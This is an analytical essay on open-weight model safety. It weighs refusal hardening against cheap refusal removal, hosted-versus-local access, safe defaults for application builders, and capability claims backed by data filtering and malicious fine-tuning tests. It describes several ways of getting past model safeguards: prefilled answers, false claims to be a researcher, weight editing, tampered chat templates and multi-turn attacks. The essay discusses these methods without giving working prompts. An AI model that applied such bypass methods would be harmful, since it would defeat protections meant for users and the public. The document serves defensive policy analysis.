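Attackers weigh the money, time, skill and risk of getting caught that each method involves. If removing the refusals takes ten minutes, an attacker has no reason to spend a week looking for a configuration that gets past them, so a developer who lengthens that search from a day to a week has not made anyone safer.

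The argument becomes stronger when people share altered models. Removing the refusals takes some skill, but the people who download the altered model need almost none. If removal costs $200 and 3,700 people download the model, that is about five cents each, and the person who removed the refusals usually charges nothing. More than half of the altered models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* came packaged for ordinary consumer hardware, and using one of these is about as hard as using the original.

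LBC's *Nazi coach on call* reports that a self-described Nazi republished an altered model as an extremist chatbot and sold access for $14.88, a reference to numbers neo-Nazis use as symbols. His customers could use it without knowing anything about model weights.

If the sceptic's argument works, it shows that developers should not spend their effort on making refusals resist changed settings. It doesn't excuse a safety claim that holds only under the default settings. If misusers go straight to the weights, the claim worth testing is that the model stays safe after its weights are changed. The argument also covers only people who want harmful help, and leaves out everyone who benefits from a model that behaves sensibly when left alone.

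We can be more exact about what better resistance to settings would achieve. Let *S* be the cost by settings today, *S*′ the higher cost after the developer has hardened the model against changed settings, and *W* the cost by weights. Then:

Gain = min(*S*′, *W*) − min(*S*, *W*)

If *W* is no higher than *S*, the gain is zero, as the sceptic says. If *W* is higher, there is a gain of at most *W* − *S*. So the sceptic is right that there is no benefit in making the settings route harder than the weights route. Raising its difficulty up to that point does help, but whether it helps much depends on how hard the weights route is.

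Suppose, with invented costs, that a fraudster runs a small model on a laptop and values his time at $20 an hour. He can get past the model's refusals by copying a published opening for its answers, which takes 15 minutes ($5), by removing the refusals himself, which takes an hour ($20), or by finding an altered copy, which takes six minutes ($2). He chooses the altered copy. If the developer improves the model until getting past its refusals by changing the settings would take 100 hours ($2,000), his cost is still $2. If nobody had published an altered copy, the improvement would have raised his cost from $5 to $20, because he would remove the refusals himself, and that increase is unlikely to stop him.

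I think the sceptic is right that, for small models that run at home, resistance to changed settings does almost nothing to stop someone determined to misuse them. Whether the replies below succeed depends mainly on other kinds of models and people.

### People who use the model through a host

People who use an open-weight model through a third-party host can change some settings, but they can't edit the weights to remove refusals while they stay with that host. A model that keeps refusing under an odd system prompt protects against misuse by these people at every host, including those that run no filter and accept any prefill.

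The sceptic will answer that users can move to a host with an altered model, but how easy that is depends on where they look. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* checked OpenRouter, a large service offering many hosted models, in October 2025 and found one uncensored model among 529. The Strategist, the commentary site of an Australian defence think tank, describes services that offer uncensored models as public and easy to find through Google. Both can be true, because mainstream companies have reputations to lose and the operators of specialist sites may not.

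The original model's refusals therefore restrain people who use a mainstream host and never look further, but they may not restrain someone who types one query into a search engine. Hadley suggests that companies that rent out computing for AI models should check on customers who run altered models at scale. This would make altered models more expensive to use for anyone without their own machines.

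### Models too large for most people to run

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes even if heavily compressed to half a byte each. Just holding them would take 18 graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each, far more memory than a laptop has.

Large models are also harder to alter. Even with eight high-end processors, Dombrowski and colleagues couldn't use their own toolkit on the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They wrote separate software to fine-tune a compressed copy, and couldn't edit it directly at all. However, Hadley cites July 2026 research that tested removing refusals from the one-trillion-parameter Kimi K2. He calls size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", since it stops being a barrier once someone with the means to run the model decides to do so.

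Kimi K3's size makes resistance to changed settings matter more when people use the model through a host. A host's customers can try different settings for the price of a few requests, but people who want altered weights have to find somewhere to run them. Size doesn't make this difference for people who run the model privately, because they have to pay for the machines whether they change the settings or the weights.

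The fraudster might pay $5 (the numbers are again invented) to get past a trillion-parameter model's refusals by changing the settings at an ordinary host. The developer's improvements would raise that to $2,000, as before. Removing the refusals himself would cost $20,000 for specialist help and rented machines, plus $600 to rent a server and run the result. He would pay only the $600 if someone else had published an altered copy, or $20 for an account if someone offered one as a hosted service.

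| Model | Altered copies | Cheapest route before hardening | Cheapest route after hardening | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | None published | $5, settings | $20, own removal | $15 |
| Laptop | Free to download | $2, download | $2, download | $0 |
| Trillion parameters | None published | $5, settings | $2,000, settings | $1,995 |
| Trillion parameters | Free to download | $5, settings | $600, download and rented server | $595 |
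| Trillion parameters | Hosted for anyone | $5, settings | $20, hosted copy | $15 |

The same improvement by the developer is worth $1,995 in one case and $15 in another, depending only on what other people have done with the weights. The developer has little control over that after release. A single hosted copy that anyone with an account can use nearly eliminates the benefit of a model's size. Hadley worries about this case, a service run from a country that doesn't object.

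I chose these amounts for illustration, and a reader who thinks removal at this scale costs $2,000 rather than $20,000 will get a different table. The gain in the first trillion-parameter row would hardly change, because the hardened settings would still be the cheapest route. If removal cost less than about $1,400, though, the fraudster would remove the refusals himself.

A gain in dollars also doesn't measure how many people it stops. Raising the cost from $5 to $600 matters only if some misusers would pay $5 but not $600. I suspect many would not pay $600, since most fraud letters aren't worth that much, but a well-funded group planning a serious attack would barely notice the expense.

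### Worse copies, late copies and removed copies

The sceptic assumes that an altered copy is as good as the original, available when wanted, and easy to find, but each of these assumptions could be false.

Some models perform worse after their refusals are removed. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals by fine-tuning, answers to harmless trivia questions typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower, although the loss was smaller in larger models. Direct editing made almost no difference to quality, but that test used 100 easy questions. Hadley warns that removing refusals at the largest scale is uncertain and often degrades the model. If so, a misuser who needs the best available chemistry help might do better with the original.

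Changing the settings can also make a model less capable. Most of the general-purpose openings that got past gpt-oss-120b's refusals also made it worse at mathematics. A directly edited copy could easily be more capable than one with changed settings, so a fair comparison should count the damage from both methods. A weak copy may also be enough for a misuser who needs it for only part of the job. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that drafted basic malware with an uncensored model and then improved it with a stronger model that still had its refusals.

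The delay before altered copies appear is a weaker argument than it used to be. The average delay was more than 24 days in 2024 and has since fallen below three, according to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, which draws on the October report by Hadley's group. For one Alibaba model it was about a day. If people use a model for a year, three days is less than 1% of that time. The average presumably reflects popular models of manageable size, since people who alter models for fun or reputation will start with those. Altered copies of a very large model may take longer to appear, and an obscure model may never have one.

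Download sites could also take down altered copies. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that 20 providers accounted for nearly 86% of downloads, so removals could have some effect. The National reports a milder proposal from Hadley's group, in which companies would keep altered models that fail an independent test out of search results and app stores, and would ask for verified identity before giving access.

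Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that some of the group's recommendations are incompatible with open research and could make the wider ecosystem less safe. He also objected to treating every altered model as harmful. Hugging Face had used open-weight models to investigate an attack on its servers after leading closed models refused to help. The maker of the free tool told NPR that he is working to keep it available if platforms start removing altered models.

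Taking down published copies of a model with its refusals removed helps only where removing them takes substantial time or money. If someone can alter a laptop model in ten minutes, deleting the ready-made copies delays them by only ten minutes. For a trillion-parameter model, a takedown could matter a good deal. In the example, deleting the published copies would raise the cost of the fraudster's cheapest route from $600 to $2,000, but only if the developer had also hardened the model against changed settings. Without the hardening, he would pay $5 either way. So the two measures work better together, which the sceptic's argument tends to obscure.

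### People who stop at the first obstacle

Many people who ask a model for something harmful are curious, angry or lazy, and they give up when it refuses. Small obstacles may be worth having to stop them, even if a patient criminal would get past those obstacles.

I find this plausible, but it supports refusals in general more than it supports refusals that survive unusual settings. Someone who gives up at the first refusal never tries a prefill. Resistance to prefilling matters for people who would change a setting but would not download an altered model, and there may not be many of them, because prefilling takes some understanding of how a model works, while downloading an altered model means choosing a different file from a list. The case for resisting system prompts is stronger. Most people can type a sentence into a box marked "instructions", so a model that drops its refusals because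 of one sentence will fail to stop a fair number of casual users.

Casual misusers also have a third option, which is to lie. In the October tests, people who said they were terrorists got a usable answer just under 2% of the time. When the same requests came from a self-described safety researcher, the figure was 16.9%. In the July tests, with different models and a different way of counting, it rose from 17% to 42%. Typing "I am a researcher" costs less than either route in the formula, so the sceptic's minimum should really have three terms:

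Cost of misuse = min(cost by wording, cost by settings, cost by weights)

If users can get past a model's refusals by lying about their profession, the developer gains nothing by hardening the model against unusual chat templates, at least until the developer fixes that weakness.

CBS News reports that Hadley's group found no evidence that terrorists or extremists had used the models in its October report, apart from the paid chatbot. However, nobody can see what people do with a model on their own computers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites research showing that cybercriminals increasingly run their services on uncensored models. NPR describes an exchange on a cybercrime forum in which a user wanted to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another user recommended the free removal tool. One exchange is weak evidence, but it fits the sceptic's prediction that misusers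 will remove refusals rather than change the settings.

### If the weights become harder to change

The sceptic's argument depends on removal being cheap with current technology. Suppose researchers find a way to train refusals that withstand months of expensive fine-tuning and can't be edited out without ruining the model. Then *W* becomes very large, the minimum becomes the cost by settings, and a model that gives way to a prefilled opening is no safer than before. A developer who had invested only in tamper resistance would have wasted the money, for the same reason that the developer of a laptop model wastes money today by investing only in resistance to settings.

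Users can get past Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals with little effort by changing its settings. A short text is enough, and it would still work if the weights were impossible to alter.

When a developer has filtered dangerous material out of a model's training data, connecting a search tool, which is a change of settings, may be easier than restoring the knowledge by changing the weights. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which such models resisted thousands of fine-tuning steps. But these models can still answer from documents that the user supplies. Some methods of *unlearning*, which try to suppress knowledge after training, defended against this until someone tampered with the weights. Casper and colleagues know of no defence that also survives tampering.

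Hadley wants developers to build refusal so deeply into a model that removing it would destroy the model's usefulness, and refusals like that might also survive a prefill. No open-weight developer has convincingly demonstrated this in public. In Alice's six models, the firmest refusals were as easy to remove as the weakest, which is a small piece of evidence against assuming that resistance to changed settings and resistance to removal go together.

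### When each side is right

Resistance to changed settings matters little for preventing misuse when misusers already have the hardware to run the model and can either remove its refusals quickly or download an altered copy that works as well as the original. These conditions hold for most small and medium-sized open-weight models, often within days of release. A developer who wants to reduce misuse of such a model should focus on limiting its harmful knowledge before improving its responses to unusual templates.

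Resistance to changed settings matters when most people reach the model through hosts that let customers change settings but won't run altered weights, and when removing refusals from the weights is expensive enough that few people do it. These conditions hold for a trillion-parameter model in the weeks after its release, and perhaps for much longer if nobody offers an altered copy as a service. Resistance also matters for any model whose weights are harder to change than its settings, such as one trained on filtered data and given a search tool.

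The two sides disagree most about models with a few hundred billion parameters. Individuals can't easily run them, but small companies can, and somebody will probably publish a version with the refusals removed within a month of release. I expect resistance to changed settings to be of some use at first and very little later, but the developer can't know in advance how long it will remain useful.

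## What safe defaults do for ordinary users and application builders

Someone determined to misuse a small open-weight model can get past its default settings or download an altered copy. The defaults matter much more to people who don't want to get past them or can't access the settings. Much of the protection the defaults provide depends on application builders, who often lose some of it by accident.

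### The people a default can protect

A man running a model on his laptop asks whether he can pour bleach on top of drain cleaner. He controls every setting but has no reason to change any of them. If the model warns him about toxic fumes by default, it protects him as well as a hosted model would.

A person in crisis who asks about ways to end their life may argue with a refusal or rephrase the question, but they probably won't edit a chat template. They need a model that keeps pointing them towards help however they ask. Children get less protection from developers' defaults, which are mostly chosen with adults in mind. Most of the models in *MinorBench*, for example, needed explicit child-safety instructions before they refused much. Children's safety usually depends on the settings that a school, a parent or an application builder chooses.

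Builders need good defaults too, because many seem to write few safety rules of their own. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) analysed a large collection of system prompts, some of them leaked, and counted 4,725 lines that state a rule in emphatic terms such as "never". Of these, 639 are about using tools and only 56 are about harmful content. The prompt writers may rely on filters or state their safety rules less emphatically. But the count is also consistent with their leaving harmful requests to the model's training, in which case an application refuses only what its model refuses by default.

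The builder's customers depend on all these choices and usually can't see any of them.

### An honest builder and a hostile customer

Suppose an electricity company builds a help-desk assistant on an open-weight model, and one customer wants it to write a letter that would trick pensioners. He can type into a box, but he can't prefill the answer, change the temperature or edit the weights, because the company runs the model. He is in the position of a hosted model's user, even though anyone can download the weights. If *c*₁ is the company's configuration, the company needs the wording claim to hold with *c*₁ in place of *c*₀:

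max over *u* of *H*(*w*, *c*₁, *u*) ≤ *L*

Safe defaults can make a large difference. A short prefill got past Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals, but a customer whose application doesn't accept prefills can't use it and has to find a prompt that works instead.

Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight open-weight models from roughly this customer's position, by sending text and reading the replies. Single-message attacks succeeded 13.1% of the time on average, and attacks spread over a longer conversation succeeded 64.2% of the time. The rates were 6.4% and 39.7% for gpt-oss-20b, and 22.0% and 92.8% for Mistral Large 2. The team works at Cisco, which sells protection for AI systems, and it used language models both to play the attacker and to judge the results. It also counted revealing a confidential system prompt as a failure, so the rates don't measure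 harmful help alone.

Refusals therefore stopped most one-off attempts but far fewer persistent ones. A builder can give a hostile customer less room by having the application answer one question at a time instead of offering an open-ended chat. The builder can also keep logs and close accounts.

A builder's instructions to the model are a weaker safeguard than they appear. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), which uses system prompts collected from real assistants, reports that models often break the rules in a system prompt even when nothing the user writes conflicts with them.

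The hostile customer can still download an altered model, so the company's precautions may not protect the pensioners, but they do keep the company from writing the letter. The precautions matter more when the customer wants something that only the application has, such as other customers' records or a tool that issues refunds, because an altered model won't give him those.

### Are removable safeguards "meaningless"?

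In October 2026, CBS News quoted cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos as saying that a company running its own model can put safeguards in place "to stop you from doing things with the model". He said people can bypass the safeguards on an open-weight model, so they are "effectively meaningless".

The UK AI Security Institute agrees that people can "trivially" disable the filters and other safeguards that developers release alongside a model. It still thinks these safeguards can help against accidental harm and misuse by unsophisticated people, and that builders can use them in their products.

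The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Cappos was talking about a person who has the weights and wants the model to do something it would otherwise refuse. He is largely right about that person, as the number of altered models on Hugging Face suggests. The institute's judgement also covers builders whose customers never handle the weights, and people who aren't trying to get around safeguards, such as the man with the drain cleaner, who benefits from one he could have removed.

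The institute's point about unsophisticated misuse is the weakest part of its case. It was writing about models released in the summer of 2025, and unsophisticated people can now download altered copies of popular models within days of release. Safeguards still stop people who don't know that such copies exist, but nobody knows how many people that is. Neither Cappos nor the institute measures harm to ordinary users, which would be hard to do when people run the models privately.

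### Secure by default

Security agencies faced a similar question about ordinary software, and answered that manufacturers should take more responsibility for security. In a guide updated in October 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in other countries call a product *secure by default* if it is secure "out of the box", with little or no configuration and no extra charge for security features (CISA, 2023).

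According to Cybersecurity Dive, the guide compares such features to seat belts, which come with every new car. It tells manufacturers to stop shipping products with shared default passwords and says that "the complexity of security configuration should not be a customer problem". Customers can still loosen the settings, but the National Law Review explains that they should know doing so exposes them to risk.

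Safe defaults work only if many users leave the settings alone. People tend to keep whatever option applies when they do nothing, which psychologists call the *default effect*. They may not know they have a choice, may find changing the setting a nuisance, or may take the default as advice.

The best evidence about people who run their own models comes from internet scans. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched daily for a year for publicly reachable copies of Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. They found 152,137 addresses in total and about 13,000 on an average day. For each of five security flaws, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses running a vulnerable version later ran a repaired one.

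By the end, 30% to 65% of the addresses had disappeared, depending on the flaw. At most about 8% of the rest had upgraded. The most common version over the whole year dated from 2024.

This evidence is indirect. Failing to install an update is not the same as keeping a chat template, and people who leave a server open to the internet are probably more careless than average. An address can also change owners. Of the servers SentinelLABS and Censys found, 48% used the same compression format, which is another hint, although it may reflect what fits on ordinary hardware as much as habit.

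Defaults can also do harm. Ollama has no built-in password protection. Its ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same machine, but the official recipe for running it in a container (a packaged copy of a program and everything it needs) sets it to accept them from any network. Someone who follows that recipe exactly can end up with a public server. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend safer defaults and alerts from hosting companies over appeals to individual owners. Ten hosting providers accounted for 46.7% of the exposure.

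Some model releases fall short of CISA's standard. DeepSeek recommends a filter for any service built on R1 but doesn't ship one, so a builder who adds nothing gets a much less safe product than DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek could reply that weights are a component, not a finished product, and that researchers don't need the filter. That is a fair point about researchers, but it leaves builders to set up the filter themselves, and they may not know they need to.

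### How builders lose safety by accident

A builder who replaces the default system prompt with one about selling shoes or filing tax returns also removes any safety instructions it contained. This may make little difference if the model's refusals come from its training, but a large one if they depended on the prompt.

The software that runs the model may also apply the wrong template, which can weaken refusals. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually release full-size weights, while other people make most of the compressed files that builders run. In April 2026, Hugging Face held over 1.8 million files in the most common compressed format, with 3,130 different templates among them. Most of that variety is probably legitimate, because different models need different templates. However, anyone who redistributes a model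 file can alter its template to make the model work against its users.

Fine-tuning on harmless data is another common cause of weakened safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier findings that general-purpose data partly removes a model's refusals, and that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to do the most damage. Many company manuals use such formats. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), harmless training data raised audio models' rate of harmful answers from single digits to as much as 87%. The researchers selected that data, so 87% is closer to a worst case than to what a typical builder would see.

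The chat template may be part of the reason. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) studied *distillation*, which trains one model to imitate another. Refusals weakened more when the harmless training examples used the chat template than when they didn't. The study suggests that training on many helpful answers in the same format may overwrite the link between that format and refusing. It recommends training without the template and then using the model with it.

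Repairs can also depend on the template. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) tested several ways of restoring refusals after fine-tuning. In a Gemma model, two of them reduced harmful answers to a low rate when the repair used the same template as the fine-tuning, but the rates were about 42% and 46% when the templates differed.

#### Compression

Most people who run models on their own hardware use compressed copies. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the space. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of a small model and a compression format. In nine of them, the general quality of the answers held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, so a builder who checked only quality would have approved all nine.

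Compression can also make a model more cautious. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour*, compared three small models with their 4-bit copies:

- Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content more often after a prefilled opening, at 24.2% against 18.0% for the original.
- Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts, at 34.8% against 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks.
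- Qwen3-4B showed no statistically reliable change.

Kaya then added random errors, as large as the rounding errors, to the weights of the two models that had changed. On average this made almost no difference, so the changes came from the particular pattern of rounding. A builder can't predict the effect from the amount of compression and has to compare each copy with its original.

Q4_K_M, the format on 48% of the servers in the SentinelLABS scan, seems to have fairly mild effects. In Kadadekar's tests, it changed the refusal rates of six models by less than three points, though one of the six copies still failed the study's wider safety checks. Kaya tried it on two models and found no shift in either.

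The effect of compression may also depend on model size. In *MOMAT* (2026), compression raised the rate of harmful answers by 3 to 4 points in a model with 7 billion parameters and lowered it slightly in one with 13 billion. *Pruning*, which shrinks a model by deleting some of its weights, also has uneven effects. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026), one small Gemma model kept nearly all its refusals with a fifth of its weights deleted, while refusals in some other small models failed quickly. Most of this work covers models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and it relies heavily on language models as judges.

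### Companion filters

A builder can make up for some of these losses with a filter that runs on the builder's server, where customers can't remove it. One option is gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies the builder's own written policy. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) presents another filter model, which comes with the software to run it, covers 119 languages and lets an administrator choose high, medium or low sensitivity.

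A builder without a written policy can borrow one from the guide that OpenAI publishes for its filter. The guide includes policies for teenagers on subjects such as dangerous challenges, harmful body ideals and violent roleplay. It recommends keeping each policy fairly short, including examples close to the line between allowed and forbidden, and sending ambiguous cases to a person.

In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run on every message. OpenAI's own services use small, fast classifiers to choose which messages to examine more closely. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches, which a small builder might struggle to afford.

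Filters also block harmless messages. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) compared several commercial filters and found that stronger security often made a system less usable. When harmful messages are rare, a filter can block more harmless messages than harmful ones. Suppose an application handles 10,000 messages a day, of which 50 are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest will stop 45 harmful messages and 199 harmless ones. A stricter setting that catches 98% and wrongly blocks 6% will stop only four more harmful messages but block 597 harmless ones, about 400 more than before. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a homework assistant, but it might not be for a bank.

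### One builder, from download to launch

Amira runs a small company that wants to sell a homework assistant for pupils aged 13 to 15. She chooses gpt-oss-20b because it fits on a modest server. She downloads the weights from OpenAI's page. When she later needs a compressed copy, she makes it herself and checks that its template matches the official one.

Before changing anything, she writes 300 requests that the assistant should turn down or handle carefully, and 200 harmless ones that an overcautious model might refuse, such as questions about trench warfare or human reproduction. She runs all 500 after every change. The results are invented, but they follow the pattern of the studies.

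| Stage | Unsuitable answers (out of 300) | Harmless questions refused (out of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Released model with default settings | 270 | 2 |
| Friendly tutor prompt | 276 | 1 |
| Child-safety instructions added | 60 | 8 |
| Fine-tuned on lesson transcripts | 105 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning dropped, model compressed | 63 | 8 |
| Filter with a ready-made teen policy | 9 | 22 |
| Policy revised with her own examples | 10 | 11 |

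The default settings barely helped her, because OpenAI didn't choose them for children. Her first prompt made things slightly worse by telling the model to be encouraging, and most of the improvement came from the child-safety instructions. The lesson transcripts were harmless but full of numbered steps and equations, and fine-tuning on them undid some of the instructions' effect. Since the tutoring had barely improved, she went back to the original weights.

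An application builder compresses a model and sees unsuitable answers rise from 60 to 63. She doesn't worry, because Kaya found that even light compression changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of individual requests without reliably changing the overall rate. If the count had risen to 100, she would have had reason to try another format.

The ready-made policy blocks too many history questions, so the application builder adds examples of acceptable ones. With those examples, 11 more harmless questions get an answer, and one more unsuitable answer gets through.

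Her 300 requests are all single messages, but pupils can spend whole evenings trying to get a rude answer. She asks a few colleagues to act as difficult teenagers. They get past the model's safeguards in several long conversations, so she has the assistant start a new conversation after every exercise. She also sets up the server so that only her application can reach the model, and the application passes on only the text pupils write.

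She can now tell schools that, with her prompt and filter, about 3% of her test requests got an unsuitable answer. She tested only 300 requests, so the true rate for requests like these could plausibly be about 2% to 6%. She shouldn't tell them that gpt-oss-20b is safe for children, because nearly all the protection comes from what she added. If she changes the prompt, updates the software or moves to a newer model, she will have to rerun the tests before repeating the figure.

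## Safety claims about what a model is able to do

A school can rely on Amira's prompt and filter because her pupils can't change them. Someone who holds the weights can change both, and can usually remove the model's refusals too. A developer who wants a safety claim to cover that person has to base it on what the model can't do.

### What no setting can bring out

Suppose a woman's ten-digit phone number appears nowhere in a model's training data. The model may refuse a user who asks for it. If the user then prefills the answer with "Her number is", the model will probably write ten digits, but they will be right about once in ten billion attempts. Getting past the refusal doesn't help the user, because the weights don't contain the number.

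A refusal claim covers every sequence of text that a user could put before the answer, so one sequence that makes a helpful answer likely is enough to refute it. A capability claim is about the weights. A new template, system prompt or prefill doesn't change the weights, so it can only elicit capabilities the model already has.

Let *A*(*w*, *c*) be the score of the weights *w*, in configuration *c*, on a test of some dangerous ability. A capability claim then has the same form as the weight-change claim:

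max over *c* and *w*′ of *A*(*w*′, *c*) ≤ *L*, for every *w*′ within reach of *w* on a budget *B*

Developers can make this kind of claim only about harms that require uncommon knowledge or skill. Any model that can write a polite letter from a bank can also write one that tricks a pensioner, so no developer could truthfully say that a useful model is unable to help with that fraud. A model may also work out something dangerous from harmless facts. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from training text that a filter has approved.

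### Removing dangerous text before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well leaving text about biological threats out of a model's training data keeps the model ignorant of them. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, using the same design but different training text.

One model was trained on all the text, unfiltered. For the others, software flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list that a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the more specialized text used in the final phase. In a milder version, a small classifier model checked the flagged documents from the final phase and kept those it judged harmless, which reduced the share removed from that phase to about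 5%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

The team started with a public set of four-option questions on biology that is harmless in itself but could help someone make a weapon. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of them right, compared with 25% for guessing, so a model can beat guessing without knowing the biology. The team therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than guessing on the harder version, but about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading. The team warns that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

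The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the same 24,453 documents to try to teach them the missing knowledge. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best defences that developers add after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, as an application builder with no harmful intent might do, gave the models none of the missing knowledge.

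The attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and the researchers say that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They expect good training material to be the main obstacle, since the question set and its documents cost over $200,000 to produce. That cost might stop a hobbyist, but it would not stop an attacker with the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test an attack with that budget. They also tested only small models that had not been trained to hold a conversation. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need much stricter filtering.

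OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss seems to have achieved far less. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained on roughly twice as much biology-related text. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. This is likely because halving the text on a subject leaves most of the facts in, since the important ones appear many times. The team suggests that attackers might gain little by putting the missing text back, but did not test this.

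Filtering training data does not help much with refusals either. O'Brien and colleagues review experiments in which developers removed toxic text from the training data, and the resulting models' refusals were sometimes easier to get past. They think this is because being rude or willing to comply takes no precise knowledge, while laboratory biology depends on facts that appear in only a small share of documents. If they are right, filtering can support a claim that a model is unable to help with biological weapons, but not a claim that it will refuse to produce hate speech.

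### What the user brings

A filtered model can still answer from a document that the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Non-experts would find these questions hard to answer without the abstracts.

*Circuit breaking*, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The table shows which defences kept the models' scores low.

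| Defence | Question alone | After fine-tuning | Abstract supplied | Fine-tuning and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Yes | Yes, up to 10,000 steps | No | No |
| Circuit breaking | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column matters most for open weights, because anyone who can fine-tune a model can also paste in a document.

These results may make filtering look weaker than it is. The team wrote the questions so that a non-expert could answer them easily with the abstract at hand, so a good score shows that the model can read. It doesn't show that the model could combine twenty papers into a working method, or notice why an experiment had failed. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can give the model a search tool could use the tool directly. The relevant quantity is what the model adds:

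Added help = success with the model and the documents − success with the documents alone

None of these experiments measured how much a model helps a person, because that would require people to attempt realistic tasks. A filtered model might give little help to a trained biologist who can already read the papers and more to someone who can't.

On a hosted service, the operator can decide who gets which documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train its model on filtered data and connect a biology database only for users it trusts. With released weights, the user makes that decision, so documents belong in *c* along with the tools.

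### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

A developer can also test a capability claim by trying to disprove it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues trained private copies of the larger model to do as much harm as possible, which they call *malicious fine-tuning*. They first removed the model's refusals, which did not reduce its general ability, and then trained it in two areas. In biology, it practised answering expert question sets and finding errors in laboratory protocols, using a web browser. In cybersecurity, it practised on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in student competitions.

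They compared the results with OpenAI's hosted model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals and also compared the results with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Trained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
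| Written questions on biological threats | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Better than all three |
| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

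Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, and the trained model still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. The cyber training made almost no measurable difference. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and its failures were mostly general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. Repeated attempts raised the success rate only slowly. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional puzzles. That many attempts might be practical on an attacker's own machine but would be conspicuous on a live target.

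OpenAI used these results to judge whether an attacker could train gpt-oss to reach the company's "High" level of risk, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help with making known threats. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the trained model did not reach High. The company also found that another open-weight model already matched or came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Both findings contributed to the decision to release.

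Testing gpt-oss after malicious training gives much better evidence than a refusal rate, although the company was judging its own product. The comparison made gpt-oss look riskier relative to other open-weight models, because they did not get the same malicious training and their worst case is probably higher than their scores. The test may also have understated what gpt-oss can do, since the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the cyber material contained no newly discovered flaws in real software.

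The cyber results have also dated quickly. In August 2025, every model in the study scored zero on the simulated networks without hints. About a year later, TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that an open-weight model had carried out such an attack from start to finish, though on a different test. The weights of gpt-oss haven't changed, but better tools and training methods can get more out of the same weights, so a capability claim should include a date.

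### When the dangerous skill is also a useful one

Developers can filter much of the biology of weapons out of training data without making a model worse at most jobs. Hacking skills are harder to remove because people who find flaws to repair them need the same skills as people who exploit them. Moonshot AI still tried to limit these skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro. A short prefill gets past that model's refusals, so any lasting limit on its help with hacking has to come from a lack of ability.

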